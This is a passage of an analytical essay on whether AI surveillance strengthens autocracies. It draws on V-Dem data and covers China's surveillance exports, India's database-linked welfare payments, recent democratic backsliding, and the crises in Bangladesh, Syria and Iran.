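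Yet they also warn that AI can do more than amplify a government's existing powers. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees and local police before it added cameras and software. A government without such a network could not have copied China's system from scratch, but it can now buy parts of it ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues therefore think that AI matters most in countries that are partly democratic or sliding toward autocracy, because it offers their leaders abilities they never had. By 2019 the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen autocracies, according to research that Frantz and colleagues cite.

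Schlumberger and colleagues go further in rejecting the amplifier view, arguing that digital tools change the nature of dictatorship itself. They compare this change to totalitarianism, which scholars in the 1950s defined partly by its monopoly over mass media and which could not have existed before those media did. If they are right, regimes that had only informants and paper files may be a poor guide to how long AI autocracies will last.

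Carrozza and colleagues name Sri Lanka, Indonesia and the Philippines as interested in buying such systems. *Democracy Report 2026*, from the V-Dem project (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), reports that Sri Lanka is becoming more democratic while Indonesia and the Philippines are becoming less so. Three countries cannot settle the matter, and what they installed may differ, but buying or wanting surveillance technology evidently does not determine whether a country becomes more or less democratic.

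### Welfare by database in India

In India, a government that has to win elections has connected benefits to a database. Since 2014 Narendra Modi's government has opened bank accounts for people who had none and registered them through a national biometric identity system. It pays small sums, typically $70 to $80, straight into poor people's accounts. During the pandemic more than 820 million people became entitled to about five kilograms of rice or wheat a month. Gardels's *'Autocratic Connectivity' In China And India* describes how Modi's party, the BJP, used these benefits to campaign. Local party workers used an app called Saral to see which voters in an area had received benefits, then visited them to remind them that Modi's government had provided them.

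When payments pass through village officials, the officials can take a cut or ask for favours in return. Direct payments bypass the officials, and recipients credit Modi for the money. This helps both the poor and the ruling party, whether or not the party intends anything undemocratic.

How many votes the benefits bring is disputed. Gardels thinks they explain much of the BJP's strength. But in the 2024 election the party lost its majority in parliament and had to govern with allies, despite ten years of bank transfers and its access to data on recipients. Gardels attributes the loss to Modi's harsh rhetoric about Muslims, which would mean that the benefits still won votes but other things mattered more. The loss could also mean that people took the grain and voted as they liked. National results fit both explanations, so a better test would be to compare similar households that did and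 did not receive benefits, especially across elections in which different parties ran the schemes.

In Venezuela, unlike in India, families whose Homeland Card payments stop have to ask ruling-party workers to restore them. A party has a much stronger hold on people if it can remove them from the rolls than if it can only remind them of its generosity. India's system would become more like Venezuela's if party workers could influence who got paid, and the data needed to do that already exist.

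Whether India is still a democracy is disputed. Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections without enough freedom for them to be fair. They point to the harassment of journalists and attacks on the opposition. Yet India's elections clearly still matter, since the ruling party lost its majority in one. Modi's government has had to care what poor voters thought of it in a way that Chinese county leaders do not.

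### Democracies lost since 2016

Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016. The change is uncertain because 21 countries are so close to the border between democracy and autocracy that they could belong on either side. The current total could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

By one count, 44 countries are becoming more autocratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 (54%) have already broken down. That rate doesn't apply to a typical democracy, because a country is listed only after its democracy scores have dropped a long way. But eight of the 13 survivors joined the list in the past two years, so their decline may continue.

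Hungary is the hardest case for the claim that wealth makes democracy safe. Its income was already $5,650 on Przeworski and Limongi's scale in 1987, and has since risen well above the level at which they found no collapses. Yet Nord and colleagues date the breakdown of its democracy to 2018, after Viktor Orbán's elected government had weakened the courts, the press and the fairness of elections. Przeworski and Limongi might not have called this a breakdown, since they judge a regime mainly by whether contested elections decide who governs, and a country can lose much of its freedom and still pass that test.

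Some of the very richest democracies have declined, but none has broken down so far. Nord and colleagues find that the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, largely because Congress did less to restrain the president, though elections were almost unaffected. They also record declines in Britain, Italy and Greece. Every country in Western Europe and North America still counts as a democracy. South Korea, another rich democracy, withstood its president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024.

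Coups still happen in poor countries such as Niger, but in most of today's failing democracies, elected leaders are eroding freedom. Media censorship has worsened in 32 of the 44 countries, and repression of civil society groups in 30. AI makes both easier, so it could make democracies more fragile. But the declines in Hungary, Serbia and India began before 2010, long before governments had useful AI tools, so AI did not start the trend.

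### Three autocracies under pressure

Several autocracies have also fallen or nearly fallen in the past three years. The table shows where each one ranks among about 90 regimes that Frantz and colleagues ordered by average digital repression between 2000 and 2017, with North Korea first.

| Regime | What happened | Wealth | Rank for digital repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh under Sheikh Hasina | Student-led protests drove Hasina out in August 2024 | Fairly poor, without a large windfall | 14th |
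| Syria under Bashar al-Assad | Rebels took Damascus in December 2024 | Very poor after 13 years of civil war | 19th |
| Iran | Survived mass protests in January 2026 by shooting protesters | Middle-income oil exporter under sanctions | 12th |

Syria, Bangladesh and Iran had all controlled the internet more tightly than most autocracies, but all three still faced crises. A study that Frantz and colleagues cite found that Syria's government used internet surveillance to repress selected opponents. This did not help it against an armed offensive that its own troops would not resist. In Bangladesh, Hasina's government shut down the internet during the protests in July 2024, but the protesters returned, and Hasina fled after the army decided not to fire on them. Iran's security forces did fire on protesters, and the regime survived.

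These outcomes depended on whether armed men fought for the regime. That supports the argument that machines able to replace soldiers would help an autocrat more than software that watches citizens. It also means that today's surveillance tools offer limited protection once a crisis has started, however much they help prevent one.

Wealth may matter as well. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman are also among the 20 regimes with the most digital repression. They are much richer than Syria or Bangladesh, and none has fallen, as we would expect if money and monitoring worked best together. But all three are monarchies, which last longer than other autocracies anyway, and North Korea and Eritrea have survived in poverty. Tunisia, whose regime fell in 2011, ranks third on the same list.

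Three regimes picked because they ran into trouble don't show how often regimes like them fail. A fairer test would follow all the regimes on the 2017 ranking and count how many high-scoring ones at each income level are still in power. This would still leave out what AI has added since 2017.

Neither collapse had produced a democracy by the end of 2025. Nord and colleagues class both Syria and Bangladesh as closed autocracies, meaning countries that do not choose their government in multiparty elections. Bangladesh, then run by an unelected interim government, moved down into that category during 2025.
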